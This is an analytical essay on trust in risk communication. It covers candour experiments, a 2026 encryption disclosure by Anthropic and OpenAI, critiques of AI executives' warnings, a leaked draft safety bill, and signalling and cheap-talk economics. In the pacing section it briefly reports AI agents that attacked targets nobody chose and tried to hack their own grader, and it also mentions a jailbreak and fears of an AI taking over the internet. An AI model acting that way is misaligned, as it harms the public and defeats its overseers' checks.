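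Inquiries tend to follow only reassurance that went wrong, so we can't use the BSE and New York air cases to estimate how often reassurance fails. They do undermine the third step of the argument, because in both cases the experts knew more than the public but less than the public statements implied.

### What candour costs

An organisation might accept an occasional scandal if candour lost it trust every week. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr et al., 2022) reports two preregistered British experiments on whether candour reduces trust, the first about COVID-19 vaccines and the second about nuclear power plants. Some participants read a message in a traditional persuasive style. Others read a balanced message that gave benefits and harms, admitted uncertainties, described the quality of the evidence and corrected likely misunderstandings.

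Readers found the balanced vaccine message as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced nuclear message more trustworthy. In both experiments, people who started with negative or neutral views, the people a worried company most needs to reach, trusted the balanced version more. The two vaccine messages made no difference to people's intention to get vaccinated, but the persuasive nuclear message won significantly more support for nuclear power, even though its readers trusted it less. A company that wants planning permission next month therefore has a reason to choose persuasion, and if it measures only support, it will conclude that candour is less effective.

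Admitting uncertainty about a number seems to reduce trust very little if the speaker says how much uncertainty there is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, wrote news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration, expressing uncertainty in words for some readers and as a numerical range for others. Across four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, with more than 5,000 people in all, numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

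In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), saying only that a figure was uncertain lowered trust in the information in both studies, and by more than giving a range did. It lowered trust in the source in only one of them. The solvent maker from the invented town would therefore do better to write "4.1 parts per billion, give or take 0.3" than "some uncertainty remains", which lowers trust more and gives residents nothing to use.

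These are averages, and individuals differ. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a review, describes studies in which people read official estimates of environmental health risks given as ranges. Between 25% and 49% took the ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An official who publishes a range will receive some complaints, and may notice them more than the larger number of readers who were satisfied and said nothing.

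Announcing precautions may lower trust more than publishing a range does. In 2003 and 2004 German researchers gave students and employees at the University of Innsbruck the same basic text about electromagnetic fields from wireless communications, but varied what it said about the controversy and the official response (Weinhold 2005, *A Precautionary Tale*). Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, reported that precautionary measures, which politicians had hoped would ease people's fears, could trigger concern, make the risk seem larger and lower trust in public health protection.

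Most later experiments have found that news of precautions makes people see more risk, according to *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018). In one study it cites, brochures about electromagnetic fields tended to raise perceived risk even when they covered only matters other than precautions, such as technical details, so being reminded of the subject may be enough to raise concern. The extra concern may not have been a mistake, since a resident who hears that the council is moving a phone mast away from a school may reasonably infer that somebody on the council is worried. Scientists could not exclude a health effect, so the experiments cannot show whether concern rose too far.

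### Trust after a failure

All these researchers measured reactions to particular messages, usually soon after people had read them. They did not return a year later to ask what reassured readers thought after some of them had come to harm. The case against reassurance depends heavily on those later reactions, and there is less evidence about them.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About a third said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical. Nearly all of that third blamed incomprehensible messages, and most thought that key information had been missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. But the survey can't show whether the communication really increased their scepticism, because people can misjudge why they changed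 their minds, and someone who already distrusts a vaccine has a motive to blame the people promoting it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Suppose that admitting uncertainty costs an organisation 2 points of trust, on a scale of 100, each time it speaks. Suppose also that after a disaster, an organisation that gave false reassurance loses 40 points more than one that gave a candid warning. If p is the chance that a reassurance proves false, reassurance preserves more trust on average only when

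40p < 2, so p < 0.05

The figures are invented, but the structure is realistic. An organisation with strong evidence of safety can easily meet the condition but has the least need to hide anything. An organisation that is unsure of its safety cannot know whether it meets the condition. The executive who approves a calming statement may have left long before the other 40 points take effect, so a policy that is bad for the company can still be good for that executive.

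Reassurance is justified when the speaker already has evidence that would calm a well-informed listener and states the limits of that evidence along with the good news. Over-reassurance means promising more safety than the evidence supports. On 18 September, the EPA could have given residents some justified reassurance by reporting which pollutants it had measured outdoors, listing those it had not, and explaining how to clean up dust that might contain asbestos.

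### "No immediate threat"

In December 2026 two AI companies had to reassure people while keeping part of the evidence secret. Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much else by relying on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind, relies on different problems to withstand future quantum computers.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued a calmer statement (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the official advice without mentioning any discovery (Anthropic 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). On 3 December Britain's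 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) briefed journalists (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses (Anthropic 2026).

| Speaker | Description of the danger | Advice or action |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" | Sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" the change to post-quantum cryptography |
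| NSA and two other US agencies, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Organisations should change sooner |
| NCSC, 3 December | "No immediate threat" | Existing deadlines stand, with the most important systems changing by the end of 2030 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Both companies will change their own systems by the middle of 2027 |

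These descriptions are compatible, but they rule out different threats. Ruling out an "immediate and widespread" threat still allows for an immediate threat to a few targets. By adding "to the public", the companies left room for a danger to governments. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, was more open about this and said that exploiting the discovery would remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. None of them said what period "immediate" covered.

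Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the joint statement to suggest that the companies' technology was not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. On the same day, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported, without naming sources, that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If VandeHei is right, the companies' statement was true but still left an experienced reporter too reassured.

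Anthropic and OpenAI referred readers to the NSA's advice, but their own statement left out its warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Most people who knew this would still install their updates and use their bank as usual. It matters more to someone whose data must stay secret for ten years, such as the keeper of a medical archive or a list of informants, because the damage could begin when someone copies the data. By Fischhoff's test for omissions, the denial was adequate for a bank customer but not for someone keeping such records.

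The companies had good reason to withhold the method of attack, since publishing it would help attackers, and they said openly that they were withholding it. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker, because defenders need to know what to replace first. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer whom Tsai quotes, inferred from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA, another widely used system, might remain usable for a while. Hostile governments can read the same guidance, so withholding the names may have hindered small businesses more than it hindered those governments.

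Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside the companies can check this without the dates. VandeHei reported that private talks with the government had been going on since the summer.

Some of the companies' statements were specific enough that they could be proved wrong. They stated that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and they gave a deadline for moving their own systems, which they had expected to take several more years. They also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics behind some of the new standards. They left out Anthropic's statement, made days earlier, that the results in those papers "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". A reader could therefore conclude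 that nobody had found anything troubling about the new standards. This omission is easier to forgive, because independent cryptographers considered the lattice attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*), and changing to the new standards remained the best advice.

The companies had their own interests to protect. In their statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to VandeHei, the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Readers would have weighed the argument differently if they had known about the request.

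The governments and companies offered similar reassurances, but these mostly repeated one another and did not amount to several independent opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, and the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did, however, vouch for the discovery as new and valid.

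So much secrecy probably did not keep people calm. Johnson described an information vacuum that filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity firms soared. The combination of "no immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate" cannot have helped. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) examined a similar problem with mobile phones, where advice to take precautions can seem inconsistent with assurances of safety and so arouse suspicion. One US official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food, although there seem to have been no reports of hoarding.

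Whitehouse gave the public more useful information. He said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the rest without doing anything. A worried customer could see why they didn't need to act, and an outside engineer could check the figure by measuring the traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI could have published the same kind of figure for their own services without helping attackers.

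## When a company warns about its own product

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous and said they needed regulation and independent testing before release. Less than three months later, the two companies told the public that their discoveries about encryption posed no immediate threat.

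If a solvent maker warned that its solvent was dangerous, it would be speaking against its own interest, and people would be right to believe it. That inference is less safe with AI, because a frightening description of a model can also advertise it. A model that can break into a bank's systems is probably also good at ordinary programming. In spring 2026 Anthropic said that its new Mythos models were so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations could use them at first. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote that this was either the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

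### The charge

Critics say that these warnings advertise a company's power, distract people from the harm its products already do, attract investors and help the company choose its own rules. Kayser-Bril (2026) made many of these arguments in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. Most industries have responded to inconvenient evidence by asking for more research, and even nuclear companies have always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk up future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

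The evidence is mainly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and in September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its words. She then praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

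This sequence suggests a strategy but doesn't prove one. Neither Altman nor Amodei signed the call for a moratorium, so its failure counts against Musk more than against them. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave politicians reason to worry. And the final AI Act added duties for the makers of the largest general-purpose models that weren't in the Commission's original proposal, which would be an odd result for a campaign to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

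ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 27 September, gives money and elections as further motives. Both companies needed fresh capital before listing their shares, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that Silicon Valley was more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about surveillance, warfare or the environmental impact of data centres. She pointed out that military AI systems "are already used to kill people".

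Shoker's complaint about priorities would deserve serious consideration even if every executive were sincere. But it fits some warnings better than others. The report lists hacking by AI agents among the present problems that the companies would rather not discuss, yet one such incident was a main subject of Amodei's warning that month.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Shoker fears the warnings will crowd out action on present harms, whereas Sacks objects that they encourage people to hold back a valuable industry. His phrase is an accusation rather than evidence, and technology investors may have their own reasons to want few rules.

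### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than the companies. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. Amodei has worked on AI risk since 2016, before Anthropic existed, although he was already in the industry.

People outside the companies share the concern, so readers don't have to rely on the companies' word alone. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, has urged those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, which does little to promote them. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sells no models, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes ways for the US government to control how fast AI advances.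 It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for government help in developing the tools to do this. Those employees are less independent than Bengio, but many of them would lose money if a slowdown hurt their employers.

This agreement is evidence that the danger may be real, but it is weak evidence about why a chief executive chooses to discuss it. A smoke alarm company, for example, profits from warning people about the real danger of fire.

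The companies' best reply is that they have also done things that cost them money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed ways in which Anthropic's conduct contradicted its warnings. Amodei responded with a list that included supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocking many biology requests, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

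Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety framework that dropped the company's promises to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and that the company needed the flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better.

He has also acknowledged the financial temptation. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on in January, he wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", and that this made AI very difficult for civilisation to restrain. Admitting a conflict of interest counts in a speaker's favour, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

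In answers to the Associated Press, Anthropic said that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

A reputation for danger can hurt a company. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. The government acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The episode shows what can happen to a company once officials treat its product as a weapon, but it does not show that Anthropic's own warnings led to the controls.

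### Seventy-five safety documents

If the warnings were part of a strategy, the companies' publications might show signs of it. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results and removed irrelevant pages. They finished collecting documents in July 2025. Just over half were blog-style updates, and most of the others were opinion pieces.

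The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that looks for how language creates and protects power. Two of them developed a list of themes by separately coding samples of the documents and comparing the results. One then applied the list to the whole collection, noting what the companies discussed and how they presented it.

The companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. They supported regulation but asked for little of it. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The documents compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, and described safety as a process that nobody could complete before release. De and colleagues conclude that this language presents the companies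 as indispensable guardians of AI while limiting outside control.

Some of this follows from the search, since researchers who look for pages containing "responsibility" will find companies talking about responsibility. The contrast with accountability is more informative, because the search included that word too and the companies still said little definite about it. The study also only partly supports the charge of distraction, because the companies wrote about bias, misinformation and toxic answers as well as catastrophes.

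A company's statements alone can't establish why it warns about its own product. An executive who fears both AI and badly written laws would ask for narrowly targeted regulation, and so would one who fears only the laws. Each company's actions when a rule it had praised was about to become expensive would be better evidence. Comparing the companies' statements with the writings of scientists who have no product could also help, by showing which habits of language are specific to companies.

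### A test for both kinds of statement

A reader can learn what a company believes from a safety statement only if a company that believed otherwise would avoid making it. Suppose two AI developers want to raise money, and only one believes that its models could cause a catastrophe. If a frightening essay impresses investors, both will publish one, and a reader cannot tell from the essay which developer wrote it. Calming statements have the same weakness, since a factory benefits from saying that its water is safe whether or not its wells are contaminated.

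A reader can ask the same two questions about a warning as about a reassurance. Does the statement commit the company to something, so that outsiders could tell if it broke the commitment? And would the company still make the statement if doing so cost it money? The second question is hypothetical, so the best a reader can do is look for times when the company made statements that did cost it money. Economists call such statements costly signals if a candid company can afford them more easily than a misleading one.

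The first two statements below come from OpenAI documents in the collection that De and colleagues studied, and the others from Amodei's September essay.

| Statement | Does it bind the speaker? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main duty is to humanity | Hardly, because few acts would clearly break it | Little |
| OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default | Yes, a customer could prove a breach | Useful training data |
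| Within a year, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet | No | Little, and it may impress investors |
| Anthropic will give outside evaluators access like that of its employees | Yes, until Anthropic withdraws the offer | Secrecy, and perhaps embarrassment |

A statement that fails the test may still be true, as the smoke alarms show. To judge whether agents could take over the internet, a reader has to look at the evidence about agents, because Amodei's willingness to say they could adds almost nothing to it. A statement can also pass the test too easily, since a company may bind itself to something it had already planned.

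### Amodei's essay on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. First, he said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. METR has also found that development at Anthropic sped up. Second, he cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable one could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

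He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The limits on speed are in the second step, which depends on rivals and government support, so the essay's central demand did not bind Anthropic. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordinating makes economic sense, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. But since he expected a joint slowdown to preserve that advantage, his support for it is weak evidence of what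 he would give up for safety.

Critics pointed out that the companies would gain from their own proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, citing a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A delay would have been a costly signal, but a weak one about AI risk, because a company can take safety seriously and still need capital. The companies also requested an exemption from antitrust law that would let them coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

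The essay's popularity with competitors is not very reassuring either. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but Leicht points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that it is very easy to favour "pacing" while nobody knows what it would require. This vagueness also lets opponents attack versions that no one has proposed and supporters promise benefits that no particular version would bring.

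The offer to evaluators does better on the test. Outsiders could see whether Anthropic kept it, and in November Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun. Letting outsiders report incidents is also a real risk for a company about to sell shares. But Anthropic can withdraw the offer, and Karpf replies that banks, which Amodei cites as a precedent, have resident supervisors only because the government requires them.

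OpenAI's pause in training is better evidence of concern than any of the speeches, because idle chips are expensive. But a company might have stopped to investigate a run of accidents for purely commercial reasons.

### The leaked bill

A month after the essay, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, so outsiders could see what the company was asking for in private. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic and is dated 29 September, a little over two weeks after the essay. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then publicly acknowledged the draft.

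Parts of the draft would bind Anthropic along with its competitors. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and submit to outside evaluation every 180 days. Evaluators would have to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent danger within 72 hours. But the draft left the size of the penalties blank, so nobody could tell how much breaking these rules would cost.

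Other parts of the bill would protect developers from the government. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

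Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft has no licensing requirements or standards for them, so evaluators could certify themselves and compete to offer the easiest audit. Developers could also pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

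The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that any override of state law "should be surgical", a word the company had earlier used for regulation itself. After the leak, Cimino admitted that this part of the draft was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite it.

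Hashim credits the draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But the draft's blocking provisions are poorly suited to the warning in Amodei's essay, that a swarm might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. A judge could reasonably decide that a danger that far off was not yet imminent, and by the time it was, an order might come too late.

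*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Cimino's explanation that the draft put proposals from June into legal language, and that the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. This reasonably explains why the draft contains no speed limits, but not why it includes clauses that would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

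Fear of the government might explain them. Officials had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. Someone can fear both powerful AI and arbitrary officials, so the draft does not prove that Amodei's warnings were insincere. It does suggest that when the two fears conflicted, Anthropic's lobbyists gave more weight to the fear of officials.

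In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic had taken some first steps of its own, which he said it hoped to formalise over time. If the next text the company's lobbyists give Congress includes those limits and specifies the penalties, that will be better evidence of the company's intentions than either essay.

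## When a statement carries information

A sign of candour, such as a published test result, helps an outsider judge a company only if a candid company is more likely to show it than a misleading one. How much it helps depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a candid company would show the sign divided by the chance that a misleading one would.

Suppose there are 200 AI developers, 100 candid and 100 misleading. An outsider who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance that it is candid at 50%. Now suppose 95 developers in each group print "Safety comes first" on their websites. Half of the 190 developers with the slogan are candid, so an outsider who reads it should still put that chance at 50%.

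Suppose also that before testing a new model, 40 of the candid developers publish a list of the tests and a date for releasing all the results, and then keep to both. This is riskier because a bad result would come out, so only 5 misleading developers do it. Of the 45 developers that do, 40 are candid, so the outsider's estimate should rise to 89%.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers and works from any starting point:

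Odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The slogan has a ratio of 95/95, or 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The published test plan has a ratio of 40/5, or 8, so even odds become 8 to 1. A sceptic who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would end at 8 to 9, or about 47%. Developers that publish no plan lose only a little credibility, because 60 of the candid ones don't publish one either. The chance that such a developer is candid is 60/155, or 39%.

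All these figures are invented, and nobody has counted misleading companies to provide real ones. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about how much to trust Anthropic can often agree on whether a misleading company would have done what Anthropic did. It also shows why counting signs can mislead. Two independent signs that each have a ratio of 8 have a combined ratio of 64, but a press office that prints one slogan would readily print ten, so the other nine add no information.

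### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as in a bomb disposal squad, an example from Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017). But listeners can't learn anything from it if the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are, like a salesman with a single product who only wants the customer to say yes.

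Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between these extremes. In their model, a speaker who knows more than the listener ends up revealing only the range in which the truth lies. The simplest version shows why. Let θ be the danger of a product on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The company knows θ and the public does not. The public wants its level of concern, y, to match the danger, while the company wants it to be lower by a fixed amount b, the company's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and the level it wants:

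Public's loss = (y − θ)²

Company's loss = (y − (θ − b))²

If a company had a bias of 0.1 and the public believed any figure it gave, it would report a danger of 0.6 as 0.5. The public would learn to add 0.1 to every figure, the company would start subtracting 0.2, and before long the figures would be uninformative.

Vaguer statements can still carry information. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and the public takes "low" to mean a danger below some cut-off, c. The public's best guess is then the middle of the lower range, c/2, after hearing "low", and the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2, after hearing "high".

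A company whose danger is exactly at the cut-off must do equally well with either word. Otherwise companies just to one side of the cut-off would switch words, and the public would have to redraw it. This company wants the public's concern to be c − b, so c − b has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

c = 1/2 + 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7. Public concern is 0.35 if the company says "low" and 0.85 if it says "high". A company at 0.6 wants concern to be 0.5, so it says "low", because 0.35 is closer to 0.5 than 0.85 is. A company at 0.8 wants concern to be 0.7, so it says "high", because "low" would leave people much calmer than the company wants.

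A third word would not help. Dean shows that each range has to be shorter than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have to measure about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, and a range cannot have a negative length. At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1. At that bias or any larger one, every company says "low" and the public learns nothing from the word.

An admission is therefore more precise than a reassurance when both are cheap talk. "High" places the danger within a range of 0.3, while "low" places it only within a range of 0.7. An AI developer that wants to impress investors with the power of its models may instead be biased toward overstating the danger, which would make "low" the more precise word. The model also depends on the public knowing which way the company leans and how far. People often don't know this about AI developers, so they should learn less from either word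 than these figures suggest.

The company loses from this as well. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that in this model the company's average loss is the public's average loss plus b². With two words, the public's loss is about 0.031 and the company's about 0.041. If the company could bind itself to tell the exact truth, its own loss would fall to 0.01. A company that doesn't yet know how dangerous its product will be should therefore want outsiders to be able to check its statements, though it may want this less once it knows the results.

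Even when the bias is small, the two words may mean nothing. Wolitzky notes that there is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the speaker's words have no connection with the facts and the listener ignores them. The owner of the solvent factory gains nothing by choosing words carefully if the people nearby have stopped listening, and they are right to ignore careless words.

Cheap talk can be informative even when a seller always wants the sale. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and a customer will buy at most one. If the seller truthfully says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie because it earns the same from either sale. So a developer's remark that one of its models is safer than another may deserve more belief than its praise of both. But the result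 is fragile, because a seller who earned slightly more from one product would have a reason to recommend it even if the other were better.

Listeners can also compare two informed speakers. Under some conditions, both will tell the truth if the listener responds to any disagreement in a way that both would dislike. This does not work if the speakers can agree on a story first. When Anthropic and OpenAI described their encryption discoveries in a joint statement, readers could not tell whether the two companies would have described them the same way independently.

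### Signals that cost a misleading company more

If a company can make safety claims without spending anything, outsiders can look at what it is willing to spend money on. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how this works with an employer who cannot tell which workers are more productive. The less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and the more productive ones are worth 2, but the employer can see only how much education each has had. A unit of education takes money and effort worth 1 for the less productive workers and 1/2 for the more productive ones.

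Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who bought the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even though in this example education doesn't make anyone better at the job. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would work.

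The example depends on education costing some workers more than others. Spence points out that if it cost them all the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A safety signal works the same way. Suppose a developer gains $100 million if customers believe its safety claims, and customers believe any developer that publishes a detailed log of every incident. A candid developer has to prepare the log for publication and accept some embarrassment, which costs it $20 million. A misleading one has to keep a second, cleaner set of records and risk being exposed, which costs it $150 million on average. Publishing would gain the candid developer $80 million and lose the misleading one $50 million, so only the candid one will publish.

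A $150 million safety conference is useless as a signal, because a misleading company can hold one for the same price. Pausing training also costs every company the same in idle chips, but a company that believes its models are dangerous gains time to make them safer.

Signals can be wasteful too. If half of Spence's workers are of each kind, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the threshold at 1.5 units of education, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after the cost of their education, so both groups are worse off. Safety paperwork could likewise leave AI companies worse off if it helped outsiders tell them apart without making any model safer.

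Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices, such as a worker's age, which they cannot. A company's closest equivalent to an index is its past. Anthropic can rewrite its safety framework, but it cannot change what the framework said in 2024 or what the company did when a promise became inconvenient.

In Spence's model, workers look for jobs too seldom to build a reputation for honesty, so they need costly signals. AI companies make safety claims all the time, so a reputation for accuracy could benefit them more than any single exaggeration. This applies only if a company expects to need its reputation later. An executive who believes the next two years will decide who controls the most important technology in history, or whose company's shares go on sale next month, has a strong reason to exaggerate now, even if it damages the company's reputation.

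### Reading silence

Most statements about safety fall somewhere between cheap talk and proof, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the two ends of a continuum. In cheap talk, speakers can say anything without penalty. With proof, listeners can verify whatever they hear, so speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

If speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, a simple argument suggests that nearly all of them will end up disclosing everything they know. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can prove its own score at no cost. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which.

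1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing.
2. Customers now know that the silent developers have 50, 30 and 10, an average of 30. The developer with 50 publishes.
3. The average of the remaining two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and everybody knows why.

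Economists call this unravelling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit the argument to work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. If the argument held everywhere, governments would not need to force companies to publish anything, because customers would assume the worst about any company that stayed silent.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game to test whether people treat silence as bad news. Some players held private information and could choose whether to share it with others. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback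 on their mistakes.

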